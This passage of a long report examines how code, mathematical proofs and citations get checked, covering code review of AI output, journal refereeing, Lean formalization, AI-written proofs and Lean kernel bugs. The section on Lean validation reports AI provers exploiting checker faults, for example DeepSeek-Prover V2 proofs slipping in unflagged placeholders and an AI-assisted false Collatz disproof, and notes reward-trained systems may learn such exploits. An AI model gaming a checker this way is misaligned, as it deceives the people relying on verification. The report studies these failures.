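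Only 9% of the invited developers responded, and all worked for one company that encourages AI use, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a retreat on the future of software development, where the first headline finding was that the bottleneck is now verification rather than writing code. LeadDev describes a survey by Flux, a software company, in which 35% of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners would not ship AI-generated code because they could not assess its risk.

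### Outages blamed on AI code

If people rely on code that nobody has checked, some of it should eventually fail in use. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also said that 35% of AI-generated code went into live use before their teams fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, a company that sells debugging tools.

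The 81% is weak evidence that AI code is worse than other code. Suppose that AI wrote 42% of a company's code, the figure from Sonar's survey, and that this code was no more likely than other code to cause incidents. If the company had three independent incidents in six months, the chance that at least one came from AI code would be 1 − 0.58³, or about 80%. Large companies with complex systems may well have more than three. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents per change for AI-written and human-written code of similar importance, but Undo's survey counts organisations. It also relies on managers to judge what caused each incident.

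### Tests in place of reading

Some experienced programmers think the answer is to stop reading the code that agents write. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes a post from 23 July 2026 by Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making programs readable. Martin says he no longer reads any code his agents write, because this is the only way he can take advantage of their productivity. Instead, he surrounds them with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and measures of code quality, and says these give him very high confidence in the code that passes them.

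The post started an argument between programmers who insist on reading every line and those who think reading holds them back. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a developer who began in 1981, takes Martin's side. Some companies have gone as far as Martin. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, as well as guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and from Debian, a large open-source project, that require human review of every pull request.

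Martin's position is more reasonable than it may sound. Suppose reviewers read 30% of changes and notice 60% of the faults in them, so they catch 18% of all faults. Tests that run on every change would catch more than twice as many, even if they detected only 40% of faults. These numbers are invented, but tests do have an advantage, because fatigue doesn't affect them and a project can refuse to merge any change that hasn't passed them.

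Martin's list also includes mutation testing, which estimates how many faults the tests catch. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. The planted flaws tested human reviewers in the same way.

But a set of tests can do well in mutation testing and still miss a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as the leaked addresses in the delivery example. Seemann, who favours writing tests before code, thinks the most common mistake in that approach is leaving out a test. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. A person who reads the code might notice an unanticipated problem, although the review experiments suggest that the chance is often small.

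Maintainers sometimes reject agents' changes that have passed automated tests. Often they object to the style or quality of the code, but sometimes the change breaks something else or doesn't solve the original problem. Not every rejection means the tests missed a fault, because maintainers differ in what they will accept. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests may reject sound solutions, because they were written to confirm one particular change rather than to define what any correct solution must do.

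Seemann first reacted to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code is correct, then reflected that reading code had never guaranteed this either. He thinks a process without human readers only has to be better than the one it replaces, as people argue about self-driving cars. He doesn't claim that software has reached that point. Settling the question would require running both processes on the same work and counting the faults that got through, including the rare serious ones.

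Martin's own practice has kept changing. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that on 19 August he wrote that directing agents was hard, focused work that used all his engineering skills, even though he barely looked at the code. A few days later he described a cycle that starts with running the program, after which agents diagnose the faults, fix them and audit the fixes. By October, according to Seemann, Martin had also retreated from his "harness", the tests and constraints around the agents that he had used in place of reading the code. This does not necessarily mean that he had gone back to reading it.

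*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these, 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Such a rule makes a person answerable for the code, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody reads it closely.

Seemann expects the law to do the same. Even if a process in which nobody reads the code let through fewer faults than human programmers do, some of the remaining faults could injure people or cost them money. He imagines a developer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the developer signed off on the release. A company that stopped reading its code would still need someone to sign off on its releases.

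## Published mathematical proofs and what referees check

A mathematical paper is supposed to contain its whole argument, so in principle a reader with the right training can check the result just by reading. Someone who doubts a chemistry result, by contrast, may have to repeat the experiment. People wrote all the published proofs below, so these proofs are a baseline for proofs by AI systems.

### Why proofs are slow to check

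Mathematicians write informal proofs for each other, in ordinary mathematical prose, and leave out steps they consider routine. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, explains that they do this because a proof with every step written out would be so long that readers would struggle to take in the argument.

A proof might state without comment that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A reader can supply the missing step in seconds by noticing that n² + n = n(n + 1), the product of two neighbouring numbers, one of which must be even. In a research paper, supplying a step can take days, and even an expert may have to think hard to confirm that a step described as obvious really is.

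Authors leave gaps in proofs for different reasons. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes a distinction from the philosopher Don Fallis. Sometimes the author has worked through the details and cut them to save space, and sometimes the author has never directly verified that the step follows. Both kinds can look the same on the page.

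The people Greiffenhagen interviewed said that refereeing a paper, which means checking it for a journal before publication, took them eight to ten hours on average. One said 50 hours was not unusual, and another had once spent about six weeks doing nothing else. Reported times in other disciplines range from two to six hours. For some papers, only about five people in the world may be able to follow all the details. Because refereeing takes so much work, editors usually ask only one referee to check whether a paper is correct.

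A few proofs are so long that people can barely verify them. Geist and colleagues quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren. Hales wanted to be confident enough in the proof to cite it, but said he would feel very fortunate to get through it in a year.

### How referees read

Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical reports in which referees assessed whether papers were correct. Many interviewees began by saying that they would not read a paper line by line. They look first for the argument's overall structure, then for the places where the difficulty must lie. One said that an expert who had already thought about the problem might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because the crucial step had to be there.

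Referees also slow down when something looks wrong, such as a result that seems too strong for the methods or writing that suddenly becomes vague. They often skip what seems plausible. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully, found it excellent and simply believed the second part. Some referees state in their reports that they did not check everything.

Checking only the steps that look suspicious is probably a better use of a referee's ten hours than giving every line equal attention, since an expert has a good idea of where proofs tend to fail. But it misses mistakes that look plausible, as does checking chatbot answers only when they look suspicious. Mistakes are also likely to be in steps that seemed obvious to the author, who would have looked harder at the others.

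In most mathematics journals, referees know who wrote the paper, and interviewees said they read the work of established mathematicians less closely than that of newcomers. But a referee may become more careful when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar area, and some authors are known for sloppy papers.

All interviewees agreed that the author is mainly responsible for correctness. One put the author's responsibility at 100% and the referee's at 85%. Another asked why a referee should go to great effort when the author bears the risk of a flaw. Yet some interviewees had met younger mathematicians who were reluctant to build on their own results until a journal had accepted them. In such cases, the author and referee each rely on the other, and the paper may get less checking than either assumes.

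Smaller studies had similar results. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six said all proofs in detail and five said some of them. One of the six also reported being happy to find a referee who checked some. Greiffenhagen also summarises a survey of 54 mathematicians by Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014), who found that some referees check every detail while others trust certain authors. Andersen (2017, 2020) interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees typically don't check every detail, but look closely at results that seem surprising or suspicious.

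None of these studies measured how often referees catch errors. The editors who answered Geist and colleagues estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, but only a handful of editors answered, and they hadn't seen most of the work they were judging. Geist and colleagues also found that referees for one mathematics conference agreed with each other about which papers to accept far more often than referees in neuroscience and information science did. That is some evidence that the mathematics referees' judgements are less arbitrary, but referees could also agree because they skipped the same plausible step.

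When referees find a problem, it is more often a step they can't follow than a plain mistake that destroys the result, which is rare. The author can usually fill the gap with a better explanation. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz sent Wiles frequent questions, which Wiles answered easily until one of them exposed a fundamental flaw that he later repaired. Katz had missed the same flaw when Wiles presented the argument in a lecture course. Occasionally nobody can tell whether a proof is correct. One interviewee spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they neither believed the proof nor found anything wrong with it.

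Small risks can also add up, because papers rely on other papers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 published theorems is false and a new result depends on 20 published theorems. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is false is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The new result may still hold if it uses only a sound part of a false theorem. But a referee who checks the new paper perfectly and doesn't check the papers it cites would miss any errors in those papers.

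### Formalization as a second reading

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If an AI system wrote the code, they also have to run further tests, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anyone who formalizes a published proof can't skip the steps that look plausible, so the work sometimes exposes errors that earlier readers missed.

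Formalization doesn't expose every error in a written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the original written proof was correct. A person or an AI system may get around a faulty step by proving the theorem in a different way, perhaps without noticing the fault. Proofs that have been formalized may therefore contain more errors than formalization found.

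### A missing condition in a physics paper

In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, a pair of fields called a Higgs doublet gives other particles their mass. The two Higgs doublet model is a popular extension that adds a second doublet. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues (2006), sets out when the model's potential is stable. The potential, V, is the energy of each combination of field values. It is stable if V never falls below some fixed number, however negative.

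Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes formalizing a paper that had become a standard reference on the subject. He chose it for a Lean library of physics results because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error. He expected the work to be routine, but found that the paper's main theorem on stability was false.

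The potential can be written as

V = K₀J₂(**k**) + K₀²J₄(**k**)

Here K₀ is zero or positive and measures the overall size of the fields. The vector **k** = (k₁, k₂, k₃) has length at most 1 and describes how the two doublets relate to each other. J₂ and J₄ are functions of **k** that depend on the details of the model.

The original claim was that the potential V is stable exactly when, for every allowed **k**, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This seems right for a fixed **k** as the fields grow. If J₄ is positive, the K₀² term eventually outweighs the other and V rises. If J₄ is zero, V equals K₀J₂, which is never negative as long as J₂ isn't. So V has a lower bound for each **k**.

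But stability requires a single lower bound on V that holds for all **k**, and having a lower bound for each **k** doesn't guarantee one. When J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, the lowest value of V for a given **k** is −J₂²/(4J₄). If J₄ shrinks towards zero much faster than J₂², that value can become as negative as we like.

Tooby-Smith found a potential in which this happens. It has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since **k** has a length of at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, and so J₂ is zero as well. The potential therefore meets the 2006 condition. To see that it is unstable, set k₃ to zero, keep the length of **k** at 1 with k₂ negative, and move k₁ towards 1:

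| k₁ | J₂ | J₄ | K₀ where V is lowest | Lowest V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.436 | 0.01 | 21.8 | −4.75 |
| 0.99 | −0.141 | 0.0001 | 705 | −49.75 |
| 0.999 | −0.045 | 0.000001 | 22,355 | −499.75 |

The lowest value keeps falling as k₁ gets closer to 1. At exactly k₁ = 1, both functions and V are zero, so a reader who examined only that case would see nothing wrong. For the formal proof, Tooby-Smith gave a method that takes any proposed lower bound and produces field values at which V is below it, and Lean checked that the method works.

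So the theorem itself was false, not just its proof. It failed only in the marginal case, on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper and thanked Tooby-Smith. They added the condition that, in the marginal case, there must be a single constant C such that J₂² ≤ CJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later research, partly because many physicists consider only the K₀² part of the potential when they study stability.

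Like the missing input checks that code reviewers so often overlooked, the mistake was a condition that wasn't there.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a research-level physics paper through formalization. The paper was also one of the first of its kind that anyone tried to formalize, so he worries that many others contain errors. He had no reason to suspect this paper, which makes the find more troubling than if he had gone looking for errors. But one early case can't give an error rate, and physics journals may not check proofs the way mathematics journals do.

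### A gap in a proof by Robert Aumann

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann published a theorem about disagreement. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If each knows the other's new probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

Axiom Math, a company whose AI system writes formal proofs, found a gap in Aumann's argument in 2026. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of a Fortune article, describes the gap as an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. The theorem still holds, and Axiom's published code, *Agree to Disagree*, includes a finished Lean proof of it. "Broken" is a rather strong word for a written proof that was incomplete.

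It isn't clear how much of this was new to specialists. Scott Kominers, an economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called colleagues about the gap, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson asks what the formalization taught that people didn't already know, noting that researchers have understood for half a century that the theorem requires both people to start with the same probabilities. That is a fair challenge to the idea that a serious error went unnoticed for 50 years. But if experts did know about the gap, students couldn't have learned that from the published paper.

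### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A much larger test came in October 2026, when Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

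Most of the problems Axiom found in those articles were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and conditions an author had forgotten to state. Another 34, or roughly one for every 440 pages, were what the company calls noteworthy deviations from the published record, which it had to resolve to complete the proof. The figure is hard to interpret because Axiom decided what counted as noteworthy, and its AI agents may have worked around other faults without recording them.

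The most substantial problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion the proof depended on, so an essential step was false, not just unexplained. The theorem is still true, and so is the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

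Formalization doesn't always reveal errors like this. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of a machine-checked proof of the theorem with the papers it was based on. The formal version often differed from the papers, but none of the differences Asher investigated showed an error in the published mathematics.

### The test of time

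Mathematicians know that journals publish mistakes. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, and an editor's partly joking remark that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Most of the people he interviewed still thought refereeing worked reasonably well, because it "adds a bit of certainty" and the rest of the certainty comes later.

On this view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem by using it. Mistakes are usually found when someone, often the author, tries to build on a result or prove it another way. Important results are used more, so their errors should be found sooner, while an error in a paper that nobody reads does little harm. For this reason, some prizes are not awarded until two years after the proof appears in a refereed journal.

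The formalization record gives little evidence that errors in important results surface quickly. Physicists cited the 2006 paper widely for about 20 years before Tooby-Smith reported the error. The faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem stood for 40 years, although the classification relied on it. Greiffenhagen cites research showing that, during that time, mathematicians working on the classification expected their community as a whole to separate serious errors from local ones.

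People who use a theorem can miss such errors because they are testing its conclusion, not its proof. If the theorem is true, it will never lead them to a contradiction, however bad the proof is. Even a false theorem will cause trouble only for someone who applies it to a case where it fails, and many physicists never needed the marginal case. Geist and colleagues also report that many mathematicians use published results without reading the proofs. Many citations may therefore add very little checking.

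The record better supports another part of the defence, that most errors can be repaired. Aumann's theorem and the Unbalanced Group Theorem both survived, and Maniatis and colleagues could correct their result by adding one condition. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees withdrew a paper from a leading journal after finding a serious mistake in it, and somebody else proved the result two years later. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a theorem apart from its proof, such as examples that fit it or related results that support it.

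But this evidence comes from a favourable sample. People mostly choose to formalize theorems they already expect to be true, and famous theorems have had the most attention, so we can infer little about ordinary papers with few readers. A theorem can also be true without having been verified. Anyone who trusted the Unbalanced Group Theorem between 1986 and 2026 because of its published proof was relying on a flawed proof, although the theorem is true.

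Some mathematicians also argue that understanding a proof matters more than checking its lines. One interviewee said that someone who reads line by line misses the overall argument. A referee who understands the subject may realise that a result is too good to be true before finding the mistake, whereas a formal proof is close to unreadable for people. This is a good reason to keep expert referees, but understanding can also make a false step seem correct. Tooby-Smith thinks many readers would naively assume that his unstable potential is stable.

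Formalization still depends on that kind of understanding. Someone who can't formalize a published step in Lean has to work out whether the step is false or the author just left out the details, as a referee does with a gap. Tooby-Smith settled the question by constructing a counterexample, and Axiom consulted group theorists whose work the classification relies on.

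## Proofs written by AI, with and without a machine check

AI systems now prove research-level theorems. Some of their proofs are informal, so people have to referee them, while others are in Lean, which leaves people much less to check.

### Thirty referees and 39 informal proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first batch of ten questions in February and released the answers about a week later. They did not grade the attempts, so participants had to work out in an online discussion which ones were correct.

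The second batch was stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that university teams had built on public models. One answer was lost to a technical fault, which left 39. Thirty mathematicians expert in the relevant fields refereed them, with two or three assigned to each answer. The referees met for two days in June, and grading ended three days later.

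| Verdict | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Correct but badly written or cited, or with errors an expert could fix without further review | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

Of the 39 answers, 22 (56%) failed. Some were easy to recognise as failures because the system described its solution as partial, but others looked complete. One cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Another used a published result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions, in an argument that needed it to hold everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error.

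The answers often covered routine steps in careful detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". Referees who start with the crucial step, as many do with human papers, are well placed to catch this. Someone who reads a few easy pages and finds no mistakes could easily be misled.

Some of the proofs were hard even for experts to check. Two answers to one problem were essentially flawless, but a referee said one was quite difficult to check line by line. For another problem, the referees spent a long time on a claim that an AI system had wrongly presented as known. They thought it was probably true, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

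ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117 in total to produce, or about $12 each. Two or three specialists then had to check each answer, so the supply of AI proofs is much easier to increase than the supply of people who can referee them.

The failure rate doesn't apply to AI proofs in general, because the problems were hard for AI and newer models are stronger. Several other models had already failed all ten problems in preliminary tests. The results came out two days after grading ended, too early to include any mistakes the referees had missed, so the exercise gives an error rate but doesn't show what share of the errors the referees caught.

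The error rate affects how far readers can trust a referee's approval. If 56% of proofs are faulty and a referee catches 80% of the faulty ones (an invented figure), about one in five of the proofs the referee approves will be faulty.

### A missing bar

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* presented results that an internal model had proved. According to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. An audit of the manuscripts in August seemed to find a reversed condition in one lemma, a smaller result that a larger proof relies on.

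The lemma is part of a proof about games for two players. A referee asks each player a question. The players can't talk to each other, but they share entangled quantum particles. Suppose the best strategy wins 90% of the time. Players who treat 100 games separately will win all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. But they can coordinate their answers across games, which might help. OpenAI's model proved that the chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows.

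An early step in the proof selects a small set of games, D. The set starts empty. Suppose the players win every game in D. How likely are they, on average, to lose one of the others? As long as that probability is above some threshold δ, the procedure adds another game that they lose with probability above δ. The condition for continuing is

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ

Here n is the total number of games, |D| is the number in D, and the sum runs over the games outside D. W_D means that the players win every game in D, and W̄ᵢ means that they don't win game i.

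Each added game multiplies the chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. That chance cannot fall below the chance of winning all n games, so the procedure has to stop. For example, if the players win all 1,000 games with probability 1% and δ is 0.1, it stops after at most 43 additions. The players then win the remaining games with an average probability of at least 90%, a bound used in the rest of the proof.

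The manuscript contained the bar, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). Without the bar, the procedure would continue while the players were likely to win the other games, which is the opposite of what the proof requires, so the auditors reported an error. They withdrew the criticism after looking at the typeset page.

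The revised record contains no confirmed substantive error in any of the principal results, but this does not establish that every argument is correct. In the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a problem about convex shapes, a reviewer could not regard some of the analytic work as fully checked.

AI reviewers could raise the same false alarm, since they may also work from extracted text. A symbol lost in extraction can make a sound proof look wrong, and it could also hide a real error.

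### What Lean checks

A person or an AI system writing a proof in Lean gives a formal statement and instructions for proving it. Lean uses the instructions to build a detailed proof and passes this to its kernel, a comparatively small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If bugs in the software that builds the proof make it faulty, the kernel should reject it. Nobody therefore has to trust the author, and it doesn't matter whether the author found the proof by luck or insight.

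The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line is

`local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul`

This makes the plus sign mean multiplication for whole numbers. The second line is

`theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl`

In May 2025, Lean's official tools displayed a theorem as 1 + 0 = 0 when it meant 1 × 0 = 0, and they reported no error. The kernel correctly accepted the theorem, because 1 × 0 is 0, but anyone who read only the displayed version would have misunderstood it.

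Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct statement is "for every number n, there is a prime larger than n". If they instead write "there is a number n and a prime larger than n", Lean will accept a proof that consists of n = 1 and the prime 2. A theorem can also start from assumptions that contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows.

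Sometimes the formal statement differs from the published one for a good reason. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes formalizing part of a landmark result in quantum computing theory. The published theorem required a parameter to be at least *md*, but a later step needed it to be at least 400*md*. The machine-checked theorem therefore has the same conclusion but covers fewer cases, which readers can notice only by comparing the two statements.

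### What people still have to check

People also need to know which axioms a proof uses, meaning the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can add more, and somebody who adds the desired conclusion as an axiom can "prove" it immediately. Authors can also mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". A Lean command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals both added axioms and unfinished steps.

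In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. A failed search could fill a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, without giving a warning. Listing the axioms the proof used would have exposed the gap.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking:

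| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement |
| List of axioms | Reveals extra assumptions and unfinished steps, including those in earlier results that the proof uses |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, to catch theorems that bypassed it |
| comparator | Runs the untrusted code in isolation and compares its theorem with a statement from someone trusted |

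To use comparator, a trusted person first writes the formal statement in a separate file that the proof's author can't change. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use, according to the instructions on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages. Redefining the plus sign in the proof would no longer work, because the theorem would not match the trusted statement. The trusted statement can still be wrong.

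The Lean guidance recommends comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. It also puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. One reason to treat them alike is that developers often train AI systems by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. A system trained this way may learn to exploit a fault in the checker if that is easier than proving the theorem. Rute wrote in December 2025 that such exploits had so far been rare.

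For well-known open problems, Rute wants the Lean community to agree on formal statements before anyone submits a proof, so that people can't choose a wording that suits them. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project already collects such statements, but writing them takes a lot of work. The project contained more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that Lean's main mathematical library lacked. Yaël Dillies, a participant in the discussion, was working on definitions that many of Paul Erdős's problems use, such as that of a planar graph.

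Minor results in new papers are harder to deal with. Timothy Chow points out in the same discussion that an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful. Elliot Glazer thinks the best advice for such a referee may be to consult a Lean expert. The machine check replaces reading the proof, but somebody still has to compare the two statements, and they may skip that step or get it wrong.

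### Faults in the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.

The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of what happened. When the kernel processed a certain kind of definition, it lost some of the information before checking it. An author could put nonsense in the unchecked part and obtain a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day.

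Comparator did not protect against this fault, because it relied on the same kernel. An independent checker called nanoda inspected the information the kernel had missed. But the false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of a different fault that its developer had only just fixed. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda fault.

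This was one of several faults found that summer, many of them with AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an earlier fix, on 22 July, for a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed further fixes in August. OpenAI's internal models had found one fault in the kernel and produced two ways to exploit it, both of which nanoda caught. But nanoda accepted a false proof that used a different fault.

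The September bug was outside Lean's kernel. Lean can run compiled code to speed up a calculation and accept the answer as an axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text operation for which the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logic. The company's researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The extra axiom appeared when they listed the proof's axioms, so anyone who followed the normal guidance would have noticed it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair five days later.

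These faults are a reason to use current versions and more than one checker, but not to doubt machine-checked theorems in general. To exploit the Collatz fault, an author had to send a malformed definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal processing would have rejected it. An ordinary proof would be very unlikely to do this by accident. Running old proofs through a corrected kernel also takes little work, whereas a referee may need weeks to recheck a long paper.

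Repair times are measured only from when somebody reported a fault. Faults may have been in the kernel for much longer, so the quick repairs are less reassuring than they sound.

Independent checkers help most when they don't share faults. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself, along with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. That work exposed a fault, which the developers fixed. But lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of the definitions involved in the Collatz case, so it shared the kernel's fault in that case.

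### Proofs too long to read

Trail of Bits puts Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million lines of Lean. Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need six and a half years to get through it. The statement, by contrast, fits on one line:

`∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A reader who knows the notation can check in a minute that this is Fermat's Last Theorem.

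Reading only the statement makes sense if the question is whether the theorem is true. The kernel checks every step of the proof. If it works correctly and the axioms are acceptable, the theorem follows, even if no one understands why.

Fermat's theorem is an unusually easy case, though, because the statement needs only basic arithmetic. Someone reading a formal theorem about quantum games would also have to check the definitions of a game, a strategy and the probability of winning. A mistake in any of these could change the theorem without making the proof invalid. The amount of reading depends on how many definitions the statement uses, not on the length of the proof.

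But a machine check doesn't help anyone understand a proof. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of the quantum games theorem in 2016 and hoped to return to the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because of the Lean version, but writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he wanted to know why anyone would try this approach and what else it could prove. He also complained that the manuscript spent pages on routine material and then introduced the crucial idea without emphasis, much as the First Proof referees had found.

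Other researchers soon built on the result. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), submitted on 11 August, uses three results from OpenAI's chapter without proving them again, including the lemma with the bar. The original guarantee depended on ε¹³, where ε is the players' smallest possible chance of losing a single game. The new paper traces the 13 to a wasteful step and reduces the exponent to 3. For a game with ε = 0.1, the factor rises from one ten-trillionth to one thousandth, so the guarantee becomes useful after far fewer games. Such an improvement requires knowing how the proof works, which passing the kernel's check doesn't reveal. *Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, on Anthropic's website, proves the exponential decline in a different way, which gives people another way to understand it.

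Understanding an AI proof can take more work than checking it. *Strong Selective and List-Decoding Direct Product Theorems for Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) describes how researchers asked a language model for a simpler version of its proof that avoided an advanced technique, rather than trying to verify the original. They questioned the model about every step until they were convinced and could reproduce the argument, then wrote the proof themselves in their own notation and took responsibility for it.

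Not every author will do this, and journals and conferences can't tell from a correct proof whether its authors understand it. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI is becoming more common at a quality comparable to papers at major theoretical computer science conferences. Feige argues that conferences and journals should re-examine their policies. A machine check may be enough if they require only that papers be correct, but if they also want authors who can explain the work and correct other people's misunderstandings of it, they will have to test for that separately.

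## Citations and technical claims that a reader could look up

Checking a research proof can take an expert weeks, so referees understandably skip steps. Looking up a citation usually takes minutes, yet people leave many citations from AI systems unchecked, and invented ones still reach courts and published papers. This suggests that people don't leave AI output unchecked mainly because checking takes too much time or effort.

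AI systems sometimes invent sources, or details about real ones, an error that many people call hallucination. A citation can be wrong in three ways, and some take more work to catch than others:

- The source doesn't exist. A quick search usually reveals this.
- The source exists but doesn't contain the quoted words. To find out, someone has to open it and search for them.
- The source exists but doesn't support the claim. To notice this, someone has to read and understand the relevant part.

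### A brief with 21 invented quotations

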